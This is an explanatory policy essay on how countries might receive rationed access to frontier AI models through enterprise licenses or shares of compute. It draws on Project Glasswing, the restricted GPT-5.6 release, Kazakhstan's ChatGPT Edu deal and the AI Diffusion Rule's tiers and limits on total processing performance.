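# Allocating Frontier AI to Foreign Countries by Enterprise Licenses or Shares of Compute

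## What is a national allocation of frontier AI, and why would access be rationed?

A national allocation of frontier AI would be a country's defined entitlement to use AI models that companies in another country develop and control. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. The supplier country is the one whose government can permit or forbid foreign access. In practice this is the United States, because most frontier models come from American developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A recipient country is any country whose government, firms or residents use the models from abroad. The two obvious units for measuring an allocation are enterprise licenses and compute, which is computing capacity for AI. As of early December 2026, no country was publicly known to hold a complete allocation in either unit, though chip exports, lists of approved organizations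 and commercial contracts each provide part of one.

### How users abroad reach a frontier model

Most foreign users get access to frontier models in the same ways Americans do. Individuals subscribe to the developer's app. Companies sign enterprise licenses, which are contracts that let an organization use the models, often for a set number of seats, with each seat covering one named user. Software firms connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Customers can also go through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, which runs the model in its own data centers.

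On all of these routes, the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, stay on machines that the developer or the cloud provider controls, and either company can cut a customer off. Putting the machines inside the customer's country changes this less than it seems to. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Merchant (2026) found that most data center investment in Australia comes from American cloud companies. Amazon will also operate the A$2 billion cloud platform that Australia is building for Top Secret material. A developer can physically transfer a model's weights into a classified facility, which protects the user from a sudden cutoff, but each new version needs another transfer, so Merchant calls such weights a depreciating asset. Countries can run models with openly published weights without a company's permission, but these models trail the frontier.

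However a country gets access, the model has to run on someone's chips. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and every token of an answer takes computation. A chip can handle many requests at once, but beyond a certain point, adding users requires more chips or slows answers for everyone. By contrast, ordinary software such as a word processor runs on the buyer's own computer, and each additional copy costs its maker almost nothing.

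A hypothetical cluster of chips that produces 10 million tokens a second could serve 200,000 people at once if each used 50 tokens a second. If each person instead ran ten AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by calling the model repeatedly, and each agent used 50 tokens a second, the cluster could serve only 20,000 people.

### Floors, caps and two sorts of license

An allocation can set a floor (a minimum that the supplier must provide), a cap (a maximum that the recipient may have), or both. A country with a floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents (compute with the performance of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) and no cap can count on that much and buy more if anyone will sell. A country with a cap of 10,000 and no floor may get nothing, because no supplier is required to sell to it.

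Export controls produce caps much more readily than guaranteed minimums. The AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 US chip regulation that the government later dropped, sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, likened them to first class, coach and no ticket. The rule capped the number of chips for countries in the middle tier but did not guarantee them any.

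The word "license" has two meanings here. An enterprise license is a private contract, while an export license is a government's permission to send a controlled good or technology abroad. A bank in Jakarta could need both a contract with the developer and US permission for the developer to serve it. In June 2026, a US export order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers from two of its models despite their contracts. The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

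### The two designs

Under the first design, the supplier grants a country a number of enterprise licenses, counted in organizations or seats, and someone in the recipient country decides which ministries, hospitals and firms get them. Access to the most restricted models is already granted in units like these, although nobody calls the result a national allocation. In late June 2026 the US government let Anthropic release its Mythos 5 model to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic had also announced plans to admit 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its program of restricted access to Mythos for cyber defense, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported. A count of organizations is easy to state and announce, but it doesn't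 specify how much work each organization may give the model, which can vary widely, as the cluster example shows.

The second design grants compute, such as a fixed number of H100-equivalents or a fixed percentage of some total. The supplier could ship the chips to data centers in the recipient country or reserve inference capacity for it on machines elsewhere. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is suited to this. Large clusters are hard to hide, a seller can withhold a physical chip, and anyone can measure computing power and report it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. The paper lists redistributing AI development and deployment among countries as one possible use of compute policy. However, a country with plenty of chips still lacks frontier access if no developer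 is willing to run a frontier model on them.

### Why ration access at all?

Developers want customers, and for most of frontier AI's short history anyone with a credit card could buy the best model on sale. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that security concerns and scarce compute were bringing this period to an end.

One security reason to ration access is misuse. If a new model can find unpatched flaws in software, its developer has reason to give it first to the people who defend that software, then to vetted customers, and to everyone only once better models exist. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI followed with a limited release of its own cybersecurity model. Leicht adds two risks specific to foreign access. Thieves could copy the weights from a poorly guarded data center abroad, and competitors could train a cheaper model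 on the stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, which deprives the developer of the time it needs to recover its costs. Leicht expects that once the US government has a formal say over access for such reasons, it will use that power as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as those over trade.

Part of this forecast came true within weeks. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). By mid-July, the choice of early customers had passed from the developers to the government, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. But the June restrictions on Anthropic were short, and Fable, the more widely sold of the two suspended models, became available again. So far, events fit Leicht's idea of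 a queue, in which most customers wait their turn, better than permanent exclusion.

Misuse is mainly a reason to vet customers. It is a weak reason to limit their number, because one account in the wrong hands may be enough for an attack, while ten thousand hospital accounts may do no harm. A limit on volume helps somewhat against distillation, because training a model on another model's answers takes a great many of them. But the case for numerical allocations has to rest mostly on scarcity.

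Leicht's argument starts from the cost of inference. A software company such as Microsoft gains from nearly every new foreign customer, but an AI developer that is short of chips has to take capacity for a new customer from an existing one or from its own research. A country that offers itself as a large market therefore has less bargaining power with the developer than it would have had with Microsoft. Leicht also thinks American firms might get priority access to American tokens, similar to an earlier proposal to give them first refusal on American chips.

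Later evidence supports the premise. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) on AI chips, updated in November, reports that demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic's October prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and judged that it would need more. Signing a contract for capacity also does not make it available immediately. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that when a data center is late, the developer has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. The developer could easily delay a foreign government that has no firm contract.

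Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reported in May 2026 that companies other than the top developers held much of the world's AI compute. Some of the shortage therefore comes from who holds the chips, and a developer with enough money can bid for them, as Anthropic did when it sought capacity from its rival xAI. Epoch expects the leading developers to take a larger share of compute, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

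### Will falling prices make rationing pointless?

Leicht writes that many people outside Silicon Valley expect AI tokens to become abundant, because investors are pouring money into data centers, competition is pushing prices down, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same answer from less computation. If this happens, countries will not need national allocations and should put their effort into using AI well.

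Leicht replies that efficiency lowers the price of a given level of capability, not the price of the best model. A model as good as Mythos may be very cheap next year, but Mythos's successor will not be cheaper than Mythos was. Leicht says that frontier capability has been getting more expensive for years, but gives no figures.

The answer depends on whether a user needs the best model or only a good one. A tax office that wants letters translated can wait a year and pay little, so the optimists are right about that kind of work. A bank defending its network cannot wait if attackers already have a stronger model. Merchant makes the same point about business, where a model that would be sufficient in isolation falls short when competitors use better ones. The reply to the optimists therefore holds only for competitive uses, and the size of the allocation a country would want depends on how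 much of its use is competitive.

Supply could also catch up. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Leicht's first remedy for the shortage is to build more data centers. Scarcity has lasted through that growth because demand grew too, but demand is not guaranteed to keep growing. The security reasons for restricting access would remain even if tokens were nearly free.

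### Where the compute is

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper from June, puts about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent in the European Union. Newer figures are similar. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips went and reported in October that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to its summary in *Geopolitics of AI*. The table gives the shares from EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026), based on data retrieved in late November.

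| Country or region | Share of world AI chip compute, 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| China | 9.9% |
| European Union | 5.1% |
| Japan | 1.6% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% |
| South Korea | 0.4% |
| Singapore | 0.2% |
| Rest of the world | 9.6% |

The 75 and 72 percent estimates measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the American share is falling. Figures for new compute suggest the opposite. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives Epoch's figure for the American share in the first half of 2026 as 78 percent. It also puts China at about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent by performance, because many of its chips are weaker models. An allocation measured in chips therefore has to specify which models count.

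The gap is even wider per person. The tracker lists 58 H100-equivalents per thousand residents in the United States and 3.1 in the European Union. Yet it also puts the share of individuals who use generative AI slightly higher in the European Union. Chips in Virginia can serve users in Lisbon, so a country's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of how many of its people have access today. It better indicates where the country would stand if foreign capacity became unavailable. Even chips on its own soil would protect it only partly, because foreign companies may own them. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

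### Who could grant an allocation?

A developer could allocate access to a country by contract. It controls the models and can promise seats or reserved capacity to a foreign government as it does to any large customer. Leicht suggests that allies offer cheap or guaranteed energy for American data centers on their territory in exchange for such promises. If the developer broke its promise, its expensive data center would lose power. But a developer cannot guarantee that its own government will let it keep the promise.

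The supplier government could allocate access through export controls. These would let it enforce a cap on a country's access but not guarantee a minimum, because permission to export does not oblige a private company to sell. To guarantee a minimum, the government would need some further power over developers or would have to buy the capacity itself.

That leaves an agreement that binds both. Merchant recommends that Australia negotiate with the US government, the leading developers and the data center companies together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious version, an international regime that would bar states without certified regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Access to chips would be the incentive to join. China is another possible supplier, but in July 2026 it too was tightening its control over who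 may use its strongest models, according to *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026).

Negotiations have started, but none is known to have produced a number. In June, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. In early July, the European Commission was still hoping to get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's October agreement with Singapore covers safety and model evaluation and contains no figure, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. The US government runs a "trusted partner" program that gives chosen companies early access to new models, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders could not say how it works. The wider American framework for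 advanced models had not been published by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, said it was unknown whether the framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

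## What does a fixed number of enterprise licenses give a country?

If the United States promised a country 100 enterprise licenses for a frontier model, the value of the promise would depend on what each license covered. A license could cover an organization, a named person or a place, so 100 licenses might reach 100 analysts or most of the country's large employers.

### Organizations, seats and sites

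An organization license covers a whole ministry, bank or hospital, and the holder decides which of its staff use the model. This favors large holders. If a country has 100 licenses, a government that counts as one organization uses one of them, while fifty agencies that count separately use 50.

Separate licenses can still be better if each has its own user limit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for vetted security teams, who get the company's strongest models, including Mythos, with fewer of the safeguards that would otherwise block their work.

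| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized simulated attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

In this program an "organization" is an account with Anthropic, and approval for one account doesn't carry over to another. Under Specialized Access, a government that put fifty agencies into one account would have 25 users to divide among them, while one with fifty approved accounts could have 1,250. Administrators count as users, so if each agency in the single account had its own, the administrators alone would exceed the limit, and the whole account would lose its special access until the number of users was back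 within it.

A framework agreement avoids the problem within government. According to Anthropic's *Partnerships*, the company agreed in October 2026 to give government customers a 40 percent discount through the US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies. Such a deal sets a price but not the number of agencies. This works when the supplier has enough capacity for everyone who signs up, but rationing presupposes a shortage.

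A fixed number of seats sets exactly how many people get access, and it lets a government give many members of a profession a little access each. But how much use a seat includes depends on the plan. Among approved users of Mythos, those on Anthropic's Pro plan have to buy usage credits for it, while those on the Max plan can use up to half of their weekly usage limit on Mythos and Fable models before paying extra. An agreement that promised 10,000 seats without naming a plan would let the developer decide how much use they included. Seats are also a poor measure of access for automated work, since a single program connected through the API can do more work than a large office of clerks.

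A site license would cover everyone who works at one hospital, port or campus, which would suit places where staff rotate through shifts. But the model runs on remote machines and staff log in from home, so in practice the "site" has to be a network or a cloud account. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (November 30, 2026) describes a similar American arrangement, in which the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. A recipient country could ask for the same arrangement in its own government cloud.

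Firms that operate across borders complicate any of these counts. Suppose a German carmaker has a subsidiary in Poland. If licenses are allocated by where a company is registered, the subsidiary uses one of Poland's, and the carmaker can get a license in every country where it has a factory. If they are allocated by ownership, the subsidiary uses a license from Germany's allocation, and Poland can give its own to a local firm. A country with a small allocation would therefore prefer the ownership rule, at least if it hosts many foreign subsidiaries and has few multinationals of its own.

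Foreign employees raise a similar problem. An organization license held by a Japanese power company would normally cover a Brazilian engineer on its staff, but a rule based on nationality would not. The US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from the models, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among the users that lost access. It serves 27 countries, so a scheme of national allocations would have to decide whose license it uses.

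Finally, a license has to define whom the holder may serve. Anthropic's program covers only work on the holder's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves other work. With that approval, a security firm can run the model for its customers. The customers don't prompt the model themselves, but receive reports that the firm's staff have reviewed. For a small country, this permission could matter more than the number of licenses, because a capable security firm could protect a hundred hospitals with one license.

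### Project Glasswing

The closest real case to allocating AI by number of organizations is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, for a total of about 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the program. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

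Later in April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed this, partly on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report that AFP summarized in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. The security concern was plausible, because that same week Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission.

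The other objection was that new users might slow the government's own use of Mythos, which agencies such as the NSA already had. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials including David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

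Counting organizations could not settle this argument, because seventy water utilities that each scan their software once a month might use less compute than one cloud company that scans all day. The government also had a stake in the outcome, since it wanted capacity for itself and was in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. A foreign country waiting for licenses would face a worse conflict of interest, because the government that approves them competes for the same compute.

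Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first partners had together used their access to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Fixing bugs was slower than finding them. Anthropic had separately scanned open-source software and reported 530 serious bugs to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, who had so far patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A country that receives licenses but has few engineers to check and fix what the model finds will quickly have more bugs than those engineers can handle.

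On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, over twice the increase that the White House had opposed in April. The company said it had worked closely with the US government in the weeks before the announcement. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so 150 was the planned number of new users.

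Anthropic did not name the newcomers. The Financial Times listed Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and seven EU countries, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. An even split across these 15 countries would give each ten organizations, but the actual division is not public. BT was the first British company to confirm that it had joined, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) described the Indian group only as a small number of undisclosed organizations.

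Anthropic chose these organizations for their software, and there is little sign that it set quotas by country. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few organizations in a country of five million could meet that standard unless they sold software or services abroad. But such a country also benefits when foreign suppliers hold licenses. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos, which benefits everyone who uses Firefox. Foreign license holders will not fix software written for one country, such as its tax system or health records system, so a small country would do well to use its own licenses for that software.

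The last public total for Glasswing is about 200 organizations. That count became harder to interpret in late June, because the list of American organizations cleared for Mythos 5, which The Business Times reported, may overlap heavily with Glasswing's. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* said Mythos 5 was available in the company's own security product and would soon be available in partners' tools, so an organization could benefit from the model without being a Glasswing member.

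On October 6, Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier. If all 200 members hold one grant each and the tier's usual limit applies, at most 5,000 people would have access. It may matter more that organizations now apply under published rules, whereas Anthropic previously assembled a list. Places are still not allocated by country, so if BT left, Britain would have no claim to another one.

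### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, only around 20 companies got access at first, each with the US government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for every customer.

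OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", which fits Axios's account better. OpenAI publicly objected to making this process permanent, partly because, it said, the process kept the model from global partners who needed it.

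The list did not last long, because by July 8 the administration had lifted the restrictions after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The list could end with the tests, but a list caused by a shortage has to last as long as the shortage does. OpenAI also planned a list of this kind, offering a very fast version of the model on Cerebras chips only to selected customers until it had more capacity.

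A country negotiating for licenses needs to know why the supplier is rationing them. If the reason is testing, an early place on the list gives the country a few weeks' head start. If the reason is a shortage, the same place could be valuable for years.

### Kazakhstan's 165,000 seats

National deals for seats already exist, though for ordinary products. The largest number here belongs to Kazakhstan, where 165,000 people are to get free licenses for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education. Astana Hub, the country's technology park, gives the division:

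- 100,000 for teachers in preschools, schools and vocational colleges
- 62,800 for university teachers and administrators
- 2,200 for members of Astana Hub's own network

The last group shows that the number of licenses can stay the same even when some go to users other than those originally intended. Freedom Holding Corp. (2025), the financial group behind the deal, had announced 165,000 licenses for educators. The final total was the same, but some of the licenses went to a technology park.

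Governments are also less involved in these contracts than the phrase "national deal" suggests. In November 2025, two Kazakh ministries signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, Freedom Holding and the telecom company Kazakhtelecom, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and OpenAI sign Memorandum of understanding to advance ai-powered education*. But the parties to the main agreement were OpenAI, Freedom Holding and a regional partner, Bilim Group, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*. Private money pays for the licenses. This spares the state budget but probably leaves the state in a weaker position if the funder and OpenAI have a dispute, because the ministries signed a memorandum, which usually binds its signatories less than a contract does.

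An agreement for a fixed number of licenses has to specify which class of model they cover and whether they include that model's successors. Kazakhstan has over 800 times as many licenses as Project Glasswing had members, but a teacher's ChatGPT Edu account doesn't help the national grid operator if it needs a Mythos-class model to search its software for flaws. Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers include new models as they come out. Without such a term, a country could keep all its licenses and still fall behind the frontier within months.

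### Who would choose the holders?

In most of these cases, the recipient country's government had no decisive role in choosing who got access. Anthropic picked the Glasswing members, and it now reviews each Specialized Access application together with the US government. In Kazakhstan, seats were largely allocated by profession, and schools and universities then allocated seats to individual teachers.

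Under a national allocation, the recipient government would presumably nominate organizations and the developer would vet them. Both should take part because they have different information. A national cybersecurity agency knows, for example, which regional utility controls half the country's water, while the developer can see signs of misuse across all its customers. The supplier government would probably keep a veto over the strongest models, as the US government had with GPT-5.6.

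The office that makes the nominations affects who gets the licenses. A cybersecurity agency would put banks and power companies first, while an economics ministry might prefer exporters and a science ministry might prefer universities. A government with 100 licenses could reasonably start with critical systems and let the rest of the economy use weaker models. That would make little sense with 100,000 seats, and each ministry could then run its own program.

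If a ministry chooses which organizations get licenses, it can favor state-owned companies and leave out critics. A newspaper or an opposition-run city could buy access for itself if it were sold openly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, as would reserving some licenses for organizations that apply directly to the developer. An auction among qualified applicants would remove the ministry's discretion, but the licenses would go to whoever could pay most, so a rural hospital would lose to a bank.

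Some countries might struggle to use all their licenses. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for background checks, devices that the organization controls and logins that resist phishing. A small testing firm without a recognized industry accreditation also needs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, among other evidence. If only 30 organizations in a country can pass, the country can use only 30 of 100 promised licenses until the government helps others to qualify. But these checks are also the design's main strength. A supplier can check a hundred named organizations but could never check a whole population, so licenses make it easier to agree to release a dangerous model abroad.

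### How much use does a license include?

The 100 organizations could all pass vetting and still get very different amounts of work from the model. Ten AI agents that each wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 43.2 million tokens a day. At Glasswing's posted price, this would cost $5,400 a day, or about $2 million a year, not counting the tokens the agents read. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits equally among 50 organizations, each would have received $2 million, enough to run these agents for about a year. With 200 organizations, each would have received $500,000, enough for about three months. Anthropic did not say it would divide the credits equally.

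Once the credits run out, a license only lets its holder buy more usage. A large bank might run a thousand agents for $540,000 a day, while a provincial hospital might afford one agent for a few hours a week, but each would count as one license in the national total. The total would also stay the same if the developer ran short of chips and slowed service to both.

A country could ask for a minimum volume with each license, such as a billion tokens a month at a fixed price. 100 licenses would then require 100 billion tokens a month, and the developer would have to set aside enough chips to produce them. The country would then be negotiating for compute, and the number of licenses would mainly determine how that compute is divided.

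## What does a fixed quantity of compute give a country?

What a country can do with 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on whether it imports the chips and runs them itself or reserves the same capacity in a developer's or cloud provider's data centers.

### Imported chips and reserved capacity

A country that owns chips can run almost any software on them. It can train a model in its own language, adapt an openly published model to its hospital records without sending the records abroad, or lend the machines to its weather service. The supplier country can refuse to sell it more chips, but those already installed keep working until they fail or are no longer worth the electricity.

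The chips don't come with a frontier model, however. Unless a developer agrees to install its weights, a ministry with 10,000 chips has to use an open model or train its own.

With reserved capacity, the country sends prompts to a model that is already running. It doesn't need a building, a power supply or engineers to run a cluster, and it can use new models as soon as they come out if the contract includes them. But it can't train a model from scratch, and it can choose only among the models the provider offers. Its data also pass through the provider's machines, so the confidentiality of the data depends on the contract and the laws that bind the provider.

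Many chips fall between these two cases, because American companies run data centers in other countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed in November to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 of them are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. These companies could run frontier models there if they have the rights to the models, but they would normally decide who gets the capacity and could sell it to customers in India or Europe. An agreement that promises a country compute therefore has to state whether it includes chips located in that country but controlled by foreign companies.

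### Units of compute

The simplest unit of compute is the chip, but chips differ greatly in speed. US export controls therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP, so a chip doesn't get a higher rating just because it works with shorter numbers.

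Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The table converts 10,000 chips of each type into other units. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and 2 kilowatts for each B200, including servers and cooling.

| Unit | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 158 million | 360 million |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | about 23,000 |
| Chip-hours per day | 240,000 | 240,000 |
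| Power | 14 megawatts | 20 megawatts |

A limit on the number of chips allows more compute with each new generation, whereas a limit on total processing performance (TPP) allows fewer chips as they get faster. The Commerce Department's announcement on Qatar gives a number of "advanced chips" without naming a model. If Qatar bought only B200s, 300,000 chips would be equivalent to about 680,000 H100s.

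TPP also leaves out memory, which matters a lot for a country that mainly wants inference. To produce each token, a chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits its output. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but can read its memory about 40 percent faster. Two countries with equal allocations in TPP could therefore produce quite different numbers of tokens.

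Chip-hours are useful when demand is uneven. Ten thousand chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the contract allowed it, a country could run 10,000 chips all year or 40,000 chips for three months, which would suit a training run. Someone else would have to use the 40,000 chips for the rest of the year, so this works better with a large cloud provider than with a national data center.

Announcements of new data centers often give their size in megawatts, the electricity supply they need, because power is hard to get. Megawatts are a rough guide to computing capacity. The Emirati company G42 is leading construction of a 5-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi, whose first 250 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. On the assumptions above, 250 megawatts could power about 180,000 H100s, or 125,000 B200s with the performance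 of about 284,000 H100s.

Tokens per second is the unit closest to what users notice, but it means little unless the agreement names the model. A larger model usually needs more computation for each token, so the same chips produce fewer tokens. A country that reserves a fixed number of chips may therefore get fewer tokens when it moves to a better model. The provider has to supply the extra chips if the agreement instead promises a fixed number of tokens per second from "the best available model".

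### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed attempt to assign amounts of compute to countries is still the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. The administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", as the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put it, without the technology moving offshore. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere and set different exceptions and limits for three groups of countries.

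*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists the countries in the rule's three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and France. Companies based in these countries could generally import chips for use there without a license after certifying that they would follow the rule's conditions. The bottom tier included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and officials would deny applications to export chips there by default. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Israel, was in the middle tier. The rule divided the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle.

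Each middle-tier country got 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. India got the same amount as Malta, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. The allocation was cumulative, so a country that had used 500 million TPP by the end of 2026 would have had 290 million left for 2027. Chips imported before 2025 did not count against it.

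The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, would have applied a presumption of approval to applications until a country reached its limit, then denied further ones. Each application had to include a purchase order or similar contract, and BIS would generally have licensed only the quantity it listed. That would have made it harder for a company to claim part of the allocation without a buyer. But the rule gave the recipient government no formal role in dividing the allocation among its companies. If one cloud company had ordered 50,000 H100s first, it would have used up the allocation, although the country's universities could still have bought chips under the exemption for small orders.

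A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States certain assurances. Separate limits applied to companies that BIS had approved in advance and to small orders. The table shows the main limits, with rounded H100 equivalents calculated at 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer of small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
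| One middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One middle-tier country whose government gave assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One nationally approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The last row shows that a country could receive more compute than its country allocation. A company based outside the bottom tier could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a "national validated end user", which gave it its own allocation in each country where BIS approved it. That allocation rose in steps to about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the standard country allocation of 50,000. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips did not count against the country's allocation. Three approved companies could therefore have brought 960,000 H100s into a single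 country.

To get this status, a company had to meet demanding rules on security and ties to China. If it was based in a middle-tier country, that country's government also needed an arrangement with the US government, and BIS could revoke the company's status if either government ended the arrangement. So a middle-tier country could have much more than 50,000 H100s, as long as it and its companies accepted American conditions.

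Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal approval, which let them build data centers in the middle tier with no fixed limit in TPP. They could put at most 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. A hypothetical American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in Brazil, nearly three times Brazil's own allocation. That limit would rise as the company's total computing power grew.

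A country could also have imported chips beyond its limit through the exemption for small orders, because BIS counted only licensed chips toward the limit. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, unless it or its parent company was based in the bottom tier. If thirty universities had each bought the maximum in a single year, together they would have imported slightly more than their country's allocation for all three years. The rule counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a firm could not have multiplied its exemption by setting up new subsidiaries.

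The rule treated access to models separately from access to chips. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Perkins Coie estimated at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. BIS would presumptively deny applications to send such weights to organizations based in the middle tier. But a company with universal approval could store them in its own secure data center in a middle-tier country, and the rule explicitly allowed companies to sell access to models through an API. A bank in Jakarta could therefore have used a frontier model over the internet, but it would have had little chance of getting a copy to run on its own chips.

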